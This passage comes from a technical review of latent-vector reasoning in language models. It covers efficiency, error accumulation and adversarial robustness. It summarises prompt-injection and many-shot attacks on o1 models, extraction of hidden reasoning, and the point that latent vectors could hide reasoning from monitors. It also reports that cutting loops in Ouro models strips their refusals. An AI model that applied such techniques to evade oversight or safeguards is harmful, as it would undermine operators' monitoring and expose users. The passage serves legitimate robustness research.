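CODI's speed-up depends on the length of the reasoning chain it is compared with. Shen and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K solutions written in full sentences, which raised GPT-2's average chain from 25 tokens to 62. CODI still used eight positions, so its speed-up rose from 2.7 to 5.9 times, although CODI itself was no faster.

The models were also less accurate when they reasoned in full sentences. GPT-2 scored 34.8% with full sentences and 44.1% with bare equations, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 54.1% and 61.6%. Switching to equations would therefore have roughly halved the time and improved accuracy without any latent vectors. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shorter chains still saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.5% with chains of 77.9 tokens and 52.8% with chains of 25.2.

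Coconut did much worse than short text in the same experiments. Xie and colleagues measured 24.2% for a Coconut model with six vectors, only three points above a model that answered directly. Cui and colleagues reached 37.0% with Coconut on a model of the same size, so training may explain some of the shortfall, but even that is well below the score for bare equations. Latent-GRPO, which adds reinforcement learning to latent reasoning, did better than the equations on GSM8K, scoring 66.3% with an average of 16.7 positions. It did worse on SVAMP, scoring 56.5% compared with 64.9%. The model that wrote equations had no reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain on GSM8K came from the vectors.

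A test with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, compares text and latent vectors at nearly equal length. The model's full written chains averaged 85 tokens and scored 82.2% on GSM8K. TokenSkip, which trains a model to leave out the less informative tokens, shortened the chains to 45 tokens and scored 74.3%. CoLaR used 43 latent positions and scored 50.7%. The two methods need about the same number of passes and the same cache, so CoLaR saved almost nothing over TokenSkip and scored 24 points lower.

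Leaving out whole steps works less well than leaving out words. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to omit the first one, two or three steps of its solutions on GSM8K, and accuracy fell quickly. Accuracy fell much less when two vectors replaced each omitted step. Latent vectors are therefore most useful for chains that are already terse, where cutting more text would remove part of the calculation. Many problems outside school arithmetic have no notation as terse as equations, so their written chains may have to be wordy.

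*Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes a short "abstract" chain of thought made entirely of discrete tokens, and suggests that it can match the efficiency of latent reasoning. If so, a model could get similar savings while still choosing a discrete token at each step. This would avoid any loss of robustness caused by continuous vectors, but not any caused by shortening the chain.

The gap in length is narrower on harder problems. Xie and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. After reinforcement learning, the written chains averaged 5,466 tokens and the model scored 37.5%. Latent-GRPO averaged 1,649 positions and scored 41.7%. The result is encouraging, although two of the four test sets are editions of a competition with only 30 problems each. The latent chain was 3.3 times shorter, about the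 same ratio as Coconut's on GSM8K, but the model still needed well over a thousand passes. So far, a handful of vectors has replaced only chains that were already short.

### What the training costs

Latent reasoning saves computation at inference but makes training slower. A model trained on written chains can learn from a whole solution in one pass because the correct text is available in advance. Coconut needs seven sequential passes for a training stage with six vectors. Caching avoids repeating earlier calculations, but each pass must still wait for the previous one, which Hao and colleagues describe as an obstacle to parallel training. With the same method, a chain of 1,000 vectors would take 1,001 passes for every batch of training problems. Wu and colleagues try to reduce this number with parallel updates.

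Longer latent chains are also harder to optimise. When Hao and colleagues raised the number of vectors per step from two to three, the training loss jumped as training moved between stages, and accuracy dropped slightly. CODI's accuracy peaked at six vectors. Shen and colleagues point out that the training signal reaches the first vector only after passing back through all the later ones, and they expect this problem to get worse as chains grow.

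For small models, the training time is modest in absolute terms. CODI took about 36 hours to train with GPT-2 on a single A100, and about 48 hours with Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama version saves 0.46 seconds per problem compared with bare equations, so the time saved would match the training time after about 376,000 problems, or fewer after subtracting the time needed to train the written-chain model. A busy service would soon reach that number. But these timings are for one problem at a time, and a server that processes many together would save less on each.

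Narrow training can also damage the model's other abilities. Xie and colleagues found that a CoLaR model trained on school arithmetic scored 25.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and the original Llama model scored 46.1%. They attribute the drop to uniform compression, but they did not test a written-chain model with the same narrow training, so the effect of the vectors can't be separated from that of the data. An operator who needed both arithmetic and the model's other abilities would have to keep a second model in memory. The weights of a one-billion-parameter model take up about 2.5 GB, as much as the caches of 68 written-chain problems in the example above.

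### How far the method has scaled

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with about one billion parameters or fewer. Hao and colleagues also used Coconut to train Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.0% with direct answering to 31.7% with Coconut for the smaller model, and from 42.2% to 43.6% for the larger. Both gains were smaller than GPT-2's 17.6 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to convert because they have had more training on language. But they also trained the Llama models with one vector per step instead of two, and for far fewer epochs, so size may not be the main reason for the smaller gains.

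The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that a larger model can benefit when it has many more latent steps and is trained with reinforcement learning, but models with seven or eight billion parameters are still small by 2026 standards. Hao and colleagues expect that consistently beating written chains will require models that learn to use latent vectors during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Their experiments and those of Shen, Lv and Xie use openly available models on benchmark problems. None documents latent reasoning in a widely deployed model, so it is unclear whether any commercial system uses it.

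## How choosing a word at each step removes small errors

Generating words takes time and memory, but it may protect a calculation from errors. Zou and colleagues argue that choosing a word at each step removes small errors, while a chain of vectors carries them forward and may enlarge them. Their argument is the most developed theoretical case that latent reasoning reduces robustness.

### Rounding a hidden state to a word

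In the pen problem, "24" had a probability of 90% and "26" a probability of 6%. Suppose a small disturbance inside the network changes these to 85% and 10%. A model that always takes the most likely token still picks "24", so its next input doesn't change, just as rounding 24.2 to 24 removes the 0.2. A latent-reasoning model doesn't round, so its next input is $h_1 + \varepsilon$, which includes the disturbance.

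Zou and colleagues call noise sub-decisional if it leaves the top token unchanged. With $l^*$ for the logits without noise and $\varepsilon$ for the noise, the condition is

$$\text{argmax}(l^* + \varepsilon) = \text{argmax}(l^*)$$

If the noise at every step is sub-decisional, meaning too small to change which token is picked, a written chain is provably identical to the one produced without noise. The first token is the same by definition. The second step therefore starts from the same text and computes the same clean logits, and the noise there doesn't change the pick either. The same argument applies to every later step.

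The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. It covers only noise too small to change any token, and gives no estimate of how often real noise is that small. Choosing a word removes most small errors but turns a few into large ones. If the model picks "26" instead of "24", the next input is the embedding of "26" with no trace of 24, whereas a slightly disturbed vector would still mostly represent 24. *CoLT* (2026), which proposes a latent-reasoning method for questions about images, uses this point to argue the opposite, that written tokens pass errors on and vectors soften them.

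The proof also assumes that later steps depend on earlier ones only through the tokens. But later positions also read the stored keys and values of earlier ones, and noise that enters in the middle layers alters these even if the model picks the same token. The theorem holds exactly only for noise added after the last layer, because no later position reads the state there. The theorem also requires the model to pick the most probable token every time. If the model samples tokens at random, a small change in the probabilities can change which token it picks.

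### The decision margin

The amount of noise a choice can absorb depends on the decision margin $\Delta$, the gap between the two highest logits. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, the ratio of the top two probabilities is $p_1/p_2 = e^{\Delta}$, and so

$$\Delta = \log p_1 - \log p_2$$

Zou and colleagues write $I$ for the top token's probability and call it the Symbolic Index. All the other tokens share the remaining $1 - I$, so the second most likely token can have at most that much. Substituting $p_1 = I$ and $p_2 \le 1 - I$ gives

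$$\Delta \ge \log\left(\frac{I}{1-I}\right)$$

The margin is at least 4.6 when $I = 0.99$ and at least 0.4 when $I = 0.6$. In the pen example, where $I = 0.9$, the lower bound is 2.2 and the actual margin is $\log(0.90/0.06)$, or 2.7.

A token changes when noise raises the runner-up by more than $\Delta$ relative to the leader. If the noise in that gap is Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the leader stays ahead with probability $\Phi(\Delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changes are therefore rare until $s$ passes a threshold, then quickly become more common. If a chain has 25 tokens, each with a margin of 4.6 and independent noise, the chance of at least one changed token is about 0.005% at $s = 1$, 2.7% at $s = 1.5$ and 24% at $s = 2$. For a chain of 1,000 tokens, the chance is 0.2% at $s = 1$ but 66% at $s = 1.5$. Many changed tokens would be harmless, but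 a long written chain has far more opportunities for a harmful one.

Zou and colleagues say that $I$ is close to 1 in written chains but lower in latent reasoning. They converted the vector at each latent step into token probabilities to measure $I$, and found values between 0.2 and 0.5 on GSM8K and below 0.6 on ProsQA. They conclude from these values that the margin in latent reasoning is close to zero.

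The bound gives only the smallest margin that a given $I$ allows, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If the top token has 60% and forty others have 1% each, the margin is $\log 60$, or 4.1, nearly as large as the one guaranteed at 99%. Below $I = 0.5$ the bound is negative and gives no information, since a margin can't be negative. All the GSM8K measurements are below 0.5. They also come from a single problem, and the ProsQA values come from a single puzzle.

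A latent-reasoning model also does not choose a word at these steps. The probabilities describe the word it would have picked if it had to output one. A vector that spreads its weight over 30, 20 and 300 has a low $I$, but the next step may still reliably use the 30. Margins matter only for the answer tokens, which the model chooses in the same way as any other language model.

### How errors build up in a chain of vectors

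To estimate how noise grows, Zou and colleagues treat latent reasoning as a function $f$ that turns each vector into the next, with fresh noise $\varepsilon_k$ at every step. If $h_k$ is the noisy vector after step $k$ and $h_k^*$ the clean one, the error $E_k = h_k - h_k^*$ is

$$E_k = \big[f(h_{k-1}) - f(h_{k-1}^*)\big] + \varepsilon_k$$

The bracket is the old error after another pass through the model. Its size depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose the vector has $d$ components and each receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The new noise then adds $d\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error:

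$$\mathbb{E}\lVert E_k \rVert^2 \le L^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert E_{k-1} \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$$

Starting with no error and applying this $M$ times, once per latent step, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert E_M \rVert^2 \le \big(1 + L^2 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)}\big)\, d\sigma^2 = \frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

At $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but the sum is $M$. The table shows how large the squared error can become, as a multiple of one step's noise.

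| $L$ | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | Limit for endless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | none |
| 1.2 | 4.5 | 18 | 178 | none |

Cui and colleagues measured an average length of 24.4 for latent vectors in GPT-2, which have 768 components. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each component has a length of about 2.8, or 11% of the average vector length. After six steps, the error could reach about 22% of that length at $L = 0.9$, 28% at $L = 1$ and 48% at $L = 1.2$.

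Zou and colleagues state their theorem with an equals sign, but they prove only the "at most" version above. This upper bound limits how large the error could get, but doesn't show that latent reasoning does fail in this way. Each step's new noise is independent of the old error, so the true multiplier may lie anywhere between 1 and the value in the table. $L$ also describes how much the model stretches errors in the worst direction, and random noise in 768 dimensions falls mostly in other directions. An adversary who searches for the worst direction could do more damage than random noise of the same size.

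If $L$ is below 1, the model shrinks old errors at each step (it is contractive), and the total error stays under a fixed limit however long the chain gets. In their separate proof that latent reasoning keeps several options open, Zou and colleagues assume that the vectors settle towards a fixed point or stay within a bounded region, and they report seeing this in practice. That fits poorly with an error that grows exponentially. Compression also keeps $M$ small. Even at $L = 1.2$, doubling six steps to twelve raises the multiplier tenfold, so the short chains that reduce the compute needed for latent reasoning also limit how far errors can build up.

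The noise in the theorem is random and independent at each step, but a trained model normally produces the same vectors each time it runs on the same question, so its mistakes are systematic. Zou and colleagues use the theorem to explain why Coconut scores below a written chain on GSM8K. However, the improved Coconut and CODI mostly closed that gap while still reasoning in vectors, so accumulated noise is unlikely to be the main cause. An irrelevant sentence in the question isn't independent noise either, because every step in both kinds of model can read it again. Choosing a word can discard the sentence's small effects at one step but can't remove it from the question.

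### Whether real vectors amplify errors

The formula assumes that each vector depends only on the one before it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested how far this holds in Coconut and CODI models built on three backbones. They set one latent vector to zero, let the model continue, and measured how much the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens changed at each later step. They did the same with written chains divided into at most six steps.

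In the written chains, each step mainly influenced the next. In the latent chains, influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector straight to the last one. The theory's simple chain is supposed to describe latent reasoning, but it more closely resembles written reasoning. Direct routes between distant steps could let a clean early vector, or the question itself, make up for noise in a later vector, but they could also carry noise from an early vector to the last step without correction along the way.

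Setting one vector to zero changed the final answer on roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8K problems in several models, and on a larger share in some others. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10% of answers. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's on the same backbone, and answers changed less often with stronger backbones. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another. Most answers stayed the same, which could mean that the model can tolerate losing a vector or that it didn't need that vector.

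Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, looked for expansion and contraction more directly. They ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on 8,792 GSM8K problems and compared the distance between successive vectors:

$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert h_{t+1} - h_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

CODI's value was negative throughout the chain, so each move was shorter than the last. Coconut's value rose sharply above zero in the middle of the chain. SIM-CoT's extra supervision removed Coconut's peak and made CODI's moves shrink faster. Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI as stable and Coconut as unstable.

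These values measure how far one sequence of vectors moves, whereas $L$ describes whether two nearby sequences drift apart, so they don't show whether $L$ is above or below 1. A model could take ever longer steps and still bring neighbouring vectors together. Duraipandian and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, in which they added noise to the question's embeddings and measured how far the latent vectors moved relative to their length. They report this for the SIM-CoT versions, where Coconut's vectors moved further than CODI's at all three noise levels. They attribute the difference to Coconut's vectors being smaller. Neither test included a written chain, so the results show differences among latent methods, not a weakness of latent reasoning in general.

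### The Gaussian-noise experiment

Zou and colleagues tested this theory with a noise experiment on GPT-2, using a Coconut model with six vectors. The test set had 330 GSM8K problems and 300 ProsQA puzzles. The written chain's accuracy stayed steady until the noise reached a threshold, while Coconut's fell even at the lowest noise levels and dropped more on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

The margin argument predicts this threshold, but the experiment's design also made it likely. The written-chain model received noise just before it chose a token, the only point where that choice can discard the noise completely. Coconut received noise in every vector it fed back, so the noise passed through all the layers and into the stored keys and values. The experiment shows that choosing a token filters noise added immediately before the choice, but not which model better tolerates the same noise added in the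 same place.

The test by Cui and colleagues came closer to adding noise at the same place, and the written chain did worse than the latent methods. They added the noise after the model had chosen its last reasoning token, so rounding to a token could not remove it. But the noise was so strong that the test is a better measure of whether a model needs its reasoning than of how it handles small errors.

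Coconut's early decline is also weaker support for the theory than it seems. Zou and colleagues take it as confirmation that the margin is close to zero. Their appendix derives a formula for the accuracy of a latent-reasoning model under noise of strength $\sigma$:

$$A(\sigma) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{C}\,\sigma}\right)$$

The constant $C$ combines the build-up of noise over the steps with the effect of the output matrix. For any positive margin, this curve is flat at low noise, so the formula predicts a plateau for vectors as well. With a margin of zero, it would give 50% at every noise level. We would expect a gradual decline if some problems had small margins and others large ones. The sample is also small. If the Coconut model solved about a third of the 330 problems, as the original did, a 5% loss would come from five or six problems. All the results come from one random seed.

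A separate experiment with Coconut did find a plateau. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, trained GPT-2 with the original recipe and mixed noise into its six vectors, replacing each with

$$r \times \text{noise} + (1 - r) \times \text{vector}$$

They generated five answers per problem by switching off random parts of the network during the latent steps. Without noise, an average of 1.55 of the five answers were correct, an accuracy of 31%. Accuracy was 30% at $r = 0.2$, 25% at $r = 0.4$ and 11% at $r = 0.6$, so the model kept 97% of its accuracy at $r = 0.2$ and 35% at $r = 0.6$. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the vectors had the length that Cui and colleagues measured, the noise at $r = 0.2$ was more than a quarter as long as what remained of the vector.

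Answers were less stable than accuracy. At $r = 0.2$, the most common of the five answers changed on 24% of the problems, presumably in many cases from one wrong answer to another. Random sampling alone may have caused some of these changes; Wang, Vu and colleagues didn't report how often the most common answer changes between two runs without noise. They suggest that the model uses only a few directions in its 768-dimensional space, so most of the noise falls in directions where it does no harm. If so, the $L$ of the worst direction would greatly overstate the damage from random noise.

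### The same model with and without words

*Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner test of discretisation, in which the only change is whether the model chooses words at each step. Its GPT-2 model reasons in vectors that each stand for a whole sentence or equation. The model can feed a predicted vector straight back as its next input, or it can decode the vector into text, encode that text as a new vector and feed that back. The weights and training are the same in both modes.

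With noise on half of the steps, the mode that went through text kept more of its accuracy on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and accuracy fell more on GSM8K in both modes. This is better evidence that words correct errors than the comparison between two separately trained models. However, the noise was artificial, and the system could turn one vector back into one sentence, which Coconut and CODI don't guarantee.

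The results without added noise show whether words also remove the model's own errors. Hwang and colleagues trained several versions. The first uses "semantic" vectors, trained to reproduce the text of a step, and the second uses "contextual" vectors, trained to predict the next step from the question and the steps so far. A third adds a training loss that pulls contextual vectors towards semantic ones, and a fourth takes semantic vectors as input and predicts contextual ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

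| Type of vector | GSM8K, vectors only | GSM8K, through text | ProsQA, vectors only | ProsQA, through text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 29.6 | 38.9 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Contextual | 37.4 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Contextual with added loss | 38.3 | 37.1 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Semantic to contextual | 29.3 | 40.3 | 85.4 | 83.8 |

On arithmetic, going through text raised accuracy by 9 and 11 points for the two versions with semantic inputs, so their predicted vectors contained errors that rounding to words could repair. For the contextual versions, it changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. On ProsQA, it lowered accuracy slightly in every version. The difference between tasks fits Zou and colleagues' prediction that arithmetic gains more from firm choices than logic puzzles do. But the benefit on arithmetic depends on how the vectors were trained, and it almost disappears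 with suitable training.

Hwang and colleagues suggest how a model could remove small errors without choosing words. It can learn attractors, states towards which it pulls any nearby vector. If a slightly disturbed version of "24" moves back towards the usual vector for 24 at the next step, the model has performed a soft form of rounding, and $L$ in the accumulation formula is below 1 around that state. This rounding is only approximate, so some errors could still remain and grow. Training can encourage attractors, and *LaDiR* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the latent vectors during training for this purpose.

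*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports a latent-reasoning model that withstands extreme noise in its vectors. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model solved 86.0% without noise and 83.6% at the strongest level, where the noisy vectors pointed in directions almost unrelated to those of the originals. The wording of the programs changed a great deal, so the vectors affected the output, but they seem to have influenced which solution the model wrote more than whether it worked. Continuous vectors are therefore not inherently fragile, but a task the model can solve with almost any vector is a poor test of error correction.

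### Low-precision arithmetic

Gaussian noise is artificial, but quantisation disturbs hidden states in ordinary use. Operators quantise a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen, to save memory and time. The rounding errors affect every layer, and the theorem about written chains doesn't cover them.

Small errors can still accumulate over a long written chain, as both *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describe. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared the token probabilities of quantised and full-precision models. The largest differences tended to occur where the model was unsure of the next token, which supports the idea that noise causes errors where the choice between words is close. At those points, the quantised models were especially likely to choose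 words such as "wait" or "but", which start a new line of reasoning. In up to 52% of the quantised models' failures, the chain had already reached the right answer and then moved on without giving it, which shows that a few changed words can make a chain fail even after a correct calculation.

There seem to be no comparable low-precision tests of latent-reasoning models. Such a test would disturb written and latent reasoning in the same way. It could compare a long written chain, which has many small opportunities for error, with a short latent chain, which has only a few steps but doesn't round them to words. The test would also need models of several sizes, because lower precision can hurt small models more. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from eight bits to four lowered the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only from 73.1% to 72.7%, while a 0.5-billion-parameter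 model fell from 21.3% to 12.8%. Most of the noise experiments on latent reasoning use a GPT-2 model with only a quarter as many parameters as the smaller of these models.

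## Whether more reasoning steps make a model harder to mislead

The second argument that compression reduces robustness concerns misleading sentences in the question. These may lead a model towards a wrong answer at first, but each further step gives it a chance to correct the mistake. A model that reasons in six latent vectors has far fewer of these chances than one that writes a thousand tokens.

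Suppose someone adds the claim "the answer is 42" to the pen problem, and a misled model has a probability $r$ of noticing the trick at each step. If the steps are independent and the model never falls for the trick again, the probability that it would still give the wrong answer after $n$ steps is

$$(1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.05$, this is 74% after 6 steps, 28% after 25 and 0.6% after 100. Both assumptions are optimistic. If every later step repeats the same misreading, more steps won't help, and a long chain also has more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

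### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

The main evidence for this argument comes from written chains of thought. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that OpenAI has since replaced. They varied how much reasoning they asked the models to do and did not train them to resist the attacks.

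In the main tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. An adversary controlled that text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. An attack succeeded only if the model gave that answer, so most ordinary arithmetic errors didn't count as successes.

One attack filled the marked text with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer prompts made it more effective, but at any fixed length its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. In another test, the adversary hid instructions in a web page that the model had to read, and more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. Reasoning also helped against a white-box attack that inserted optimised vectors in place of words, although enough of these vectors still defeated the model at the highest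 levels of reasoning tested.

Zaremba and colleagues published a chain of thought that shows the kind of correction the argument describes. After 22 examples that all gave 42 as the answer, the model considered answering 42 too. It then returned to the instruction to ignore the marked text and worked out that 66 × 53 is 3,498.

There were several exceptions:

- More reasoning gave little protection when the rule itself was ambiguous. Adversaries could reword a harmful request until an answer no longer clearly broke the rule.
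- Some attacks failed at very low levels of reasoning, apparently because the model couldn't carry out the adversary's instructions. Their success rate rose before it fell.
- A prompt that persuaded the model to reason less made attacks more effective, especially against o1-mini.
- At all but the lowest requested level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of problems where the model reasoned longest than on those of median length. The extra reasoning may have been unproductive, or the attack may have caused both the confusion and the length.

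Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Almost all of that drop occurred by the third level, where 21% worked.

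### Open models and exposed reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a fixed budget of between 100 and 16,000 tokens for the reasoning chain, stopping it when it reached the budget and adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to finish early.

With the smallest reasoning budget, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions that an adversary had placed in its input, compared with about 75% with the largest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed in any of the models.

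Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit rules in the prompts, such as an order not to follow instructions in the data. A longer chain gave the model more room to recall and apply the rule. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems without such a rule, so longer reasoning may help less there.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning as well as the answer. They now counted an attack as successful if the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the chain. For R1-Qwen-14B, robustness to stray instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something forbidden, the probability that a chain of $L$ tokens contains it somewhere is

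$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

At $p = 0.0001$, the lower bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because lengthening a text can't remove what it already contains. A chain might repeat a stray instruction and still reach the right answer. Wu and colleagues accept that this matters little to an adversary who wants to change the answer, but it matters a great deal if the chain reveals a password.

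Hiding the reasoning chain only partly protects a model. If the model can call outside tools while reasoning, a harmful call takes effect whether or not anyone can read the chain. In a simulation of this setting, Phi-4-reason's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Participants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini.

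Latent vectors might avoid much of this exposure, since they contain no text to read and the model can't write a tool call until it switches back to text. But someone with access to the model's internals might recover a secret from them, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered intermediate results from Coconut's vectors. The vectors would also hide the reasoning from operators who monitor the model for signs of an attack.

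### Why extra computation may help some models more

Images were another exception to the o1 results. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that more reasoning reduced an attack's success rate on a set of altered photographs only from 46% to 39%. Their proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra computation helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model has to understand an altered image well enough to follow instructions about it before further reasoning can help.

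To test this, they compared three related vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs). In one experiment, an adversary adjusted an image step by step until the model misdescribed an object. The defence was an instruction, given once or five times, to trust a correct written description over the image. In another experiment, the models classified altered photographs with or without a written chain of reasoning.

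| Model | Adversarial training | Steps to break, no instruction | Steps, given once | Steps, given five times | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The first experiment supports the hypothesis. A single instruction doubled the number of steps needed to break the most robust model, but added less than 20% for the other two. The second experiment is less convincing. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models gained significantly from a chain, but all three improved by 17% or 18% of their starting accuracy. The absolute gains differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, or nine of the 200 images.

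Repeating an instruction also adds computation without adding sequential reasoning steps, because the model can read all five copies in one pass. The first experiment therefore shows only how robustness interacts with extra computation. If the hypothesis extends to latent reasoning, adding vectors to a model trained only on clean arithmetic problems would do little to protect it from irrelevant numbers.

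### More steps without more words

None of these experiments separates the effect of taking more steps from the effect of writing them in words. A longer written chain adds passes through the model, token choices, and text that later steps can use. Any of these could explain the gains.

Adding latent vectors should make answers less robust if noise accumulates from one vector to the next, as the first theory holds, but more robust if further steps allow correction, as the second holds. Both theories could be true of the same model, since the first concerns noise inside the model and the second concerns misleading content in the question. An extra vector might help against an irrelevant sentence but also carry more internal noise to the answer.

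Comparisons between existing methods give only weak evidence about whether more steps help. In the five-token white-box test by Chen and colleagues, Render-of-Thought retained 17% of its clean accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 7% for CODI. Render-of-Thought uses 32 vectors in its original form and CODI uses six, so the result is consistent with more steps helping. But the two methods differ in their backbones and training targets, and on MultiArith, a simpler arithmetic set, CODI retained slightly more of its clean accuracy than Render-of-Thought.

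*CoLT* compares three ways of answering questions about images. When the researchers covered 30% of each image on one benchmark, accuracy fell by 19.0% for direct answers, 13.8% for written chains and 9.0% for latent reasoning. Reasoning seems to have helped even when it wasn't written out, but covering part of an image removes information rather than adding something misleading.

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) mixes latent steps with selected written tokens, many of them numbers. With Gaussian noise added to its hidden states, the model lost less accuracy on GSM8K than Coconut did. The written tokens might have helped by rounding off noise or by giving the model more steps, but the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

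### Looped models

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, allow a more direct test. They pass their hidden states through the same block of layers several times before producing each token. An operator can change the number of loops, and so the number of internal steps, without retraining the model or adding words. Looped models are an imperfect substitute for latent-reasoning models, because the loops take place within each token and the model may still write out a long chain of thought.

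Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, examined eight models of two designs:

$$\text{carry loop: } h_{k+1} = f(h_k) \qquad\qquad \text{re-read loop: } h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

A carry loop receives the question $x$ only at the start, so later iterations can use it only through the hidden state, while a re-read loop receives the question again at every iteration. The error-accumulation theorem of Zou and colleagues assumes a carry loop, but Coconut and CODI are closer to re-read loops.

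Noise in the starting state disrupted the carry models far more than the re-read models. All five carry models produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. The three re-read models kept their usual rates of broken answers and refusals even when it was fifty times as large. This comparison favours the re-read models, which start from random states in training and receive an undamaged copy of the question at every loop. In a carry model, the starting state is the question, so the noise damages the question.

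The number of loops didn't predict robustness. Parcae, with eight loops, withstood the noise as well as two re-read models with 16. LoopUS, with 20 loops, was as fragile as the other carry models, which ran six. This counts against a simple version of either theory, although the models differ in many other ways.

Extra loops also corrected fewer mistakes than the second argument would suggest. In six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of the answer tokens did not change after the first loop. Later loops mostly widened the gap between the top two tokens, which could still make the choice more resistant to noise. To see whether loops fix wrong guesses, Olszowiec and colleagues had each model predict the next token of the question at every loop. The accuracy of Huginn, a re-read model, rose from 45.4% to 62.0% and then levelled off. In the version of Ouro-1.4B tuned for reasoning, the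 loops turned 7.0% of predictions from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong.

Ouro's base models, trained with four loops, predicted best at the third or fourth and got worse when they continued to six. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) shows that this decline depends partly on the design of the loop. When run for more loops than in training, a conventional looped model with 191 million parameters saw its prediction loss rise by 0.454, compared with only 0.060 for a redesigned version. Too many steps can therefore make predictions worse even without added noise.

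### Running fewer loops

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator cuts loops to save computation. They measured accuracy on 120 GSM8K problems and the share of harmful requests that received real help, excluding incoherent replies.

| Loops | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking: GSM8K accuracy | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking: harmful help | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking: GSM8K accuracy | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking: harmful help |
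|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 80.0% | 3.5% |

With two loops instead of four, the smaller model kept 89% of its accuracy but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. It could still recognise these requests, since a simple classifier could identify them from the hidden state almost as well after one loop as after four. The later loops mainly turned that recognition into a refusal.

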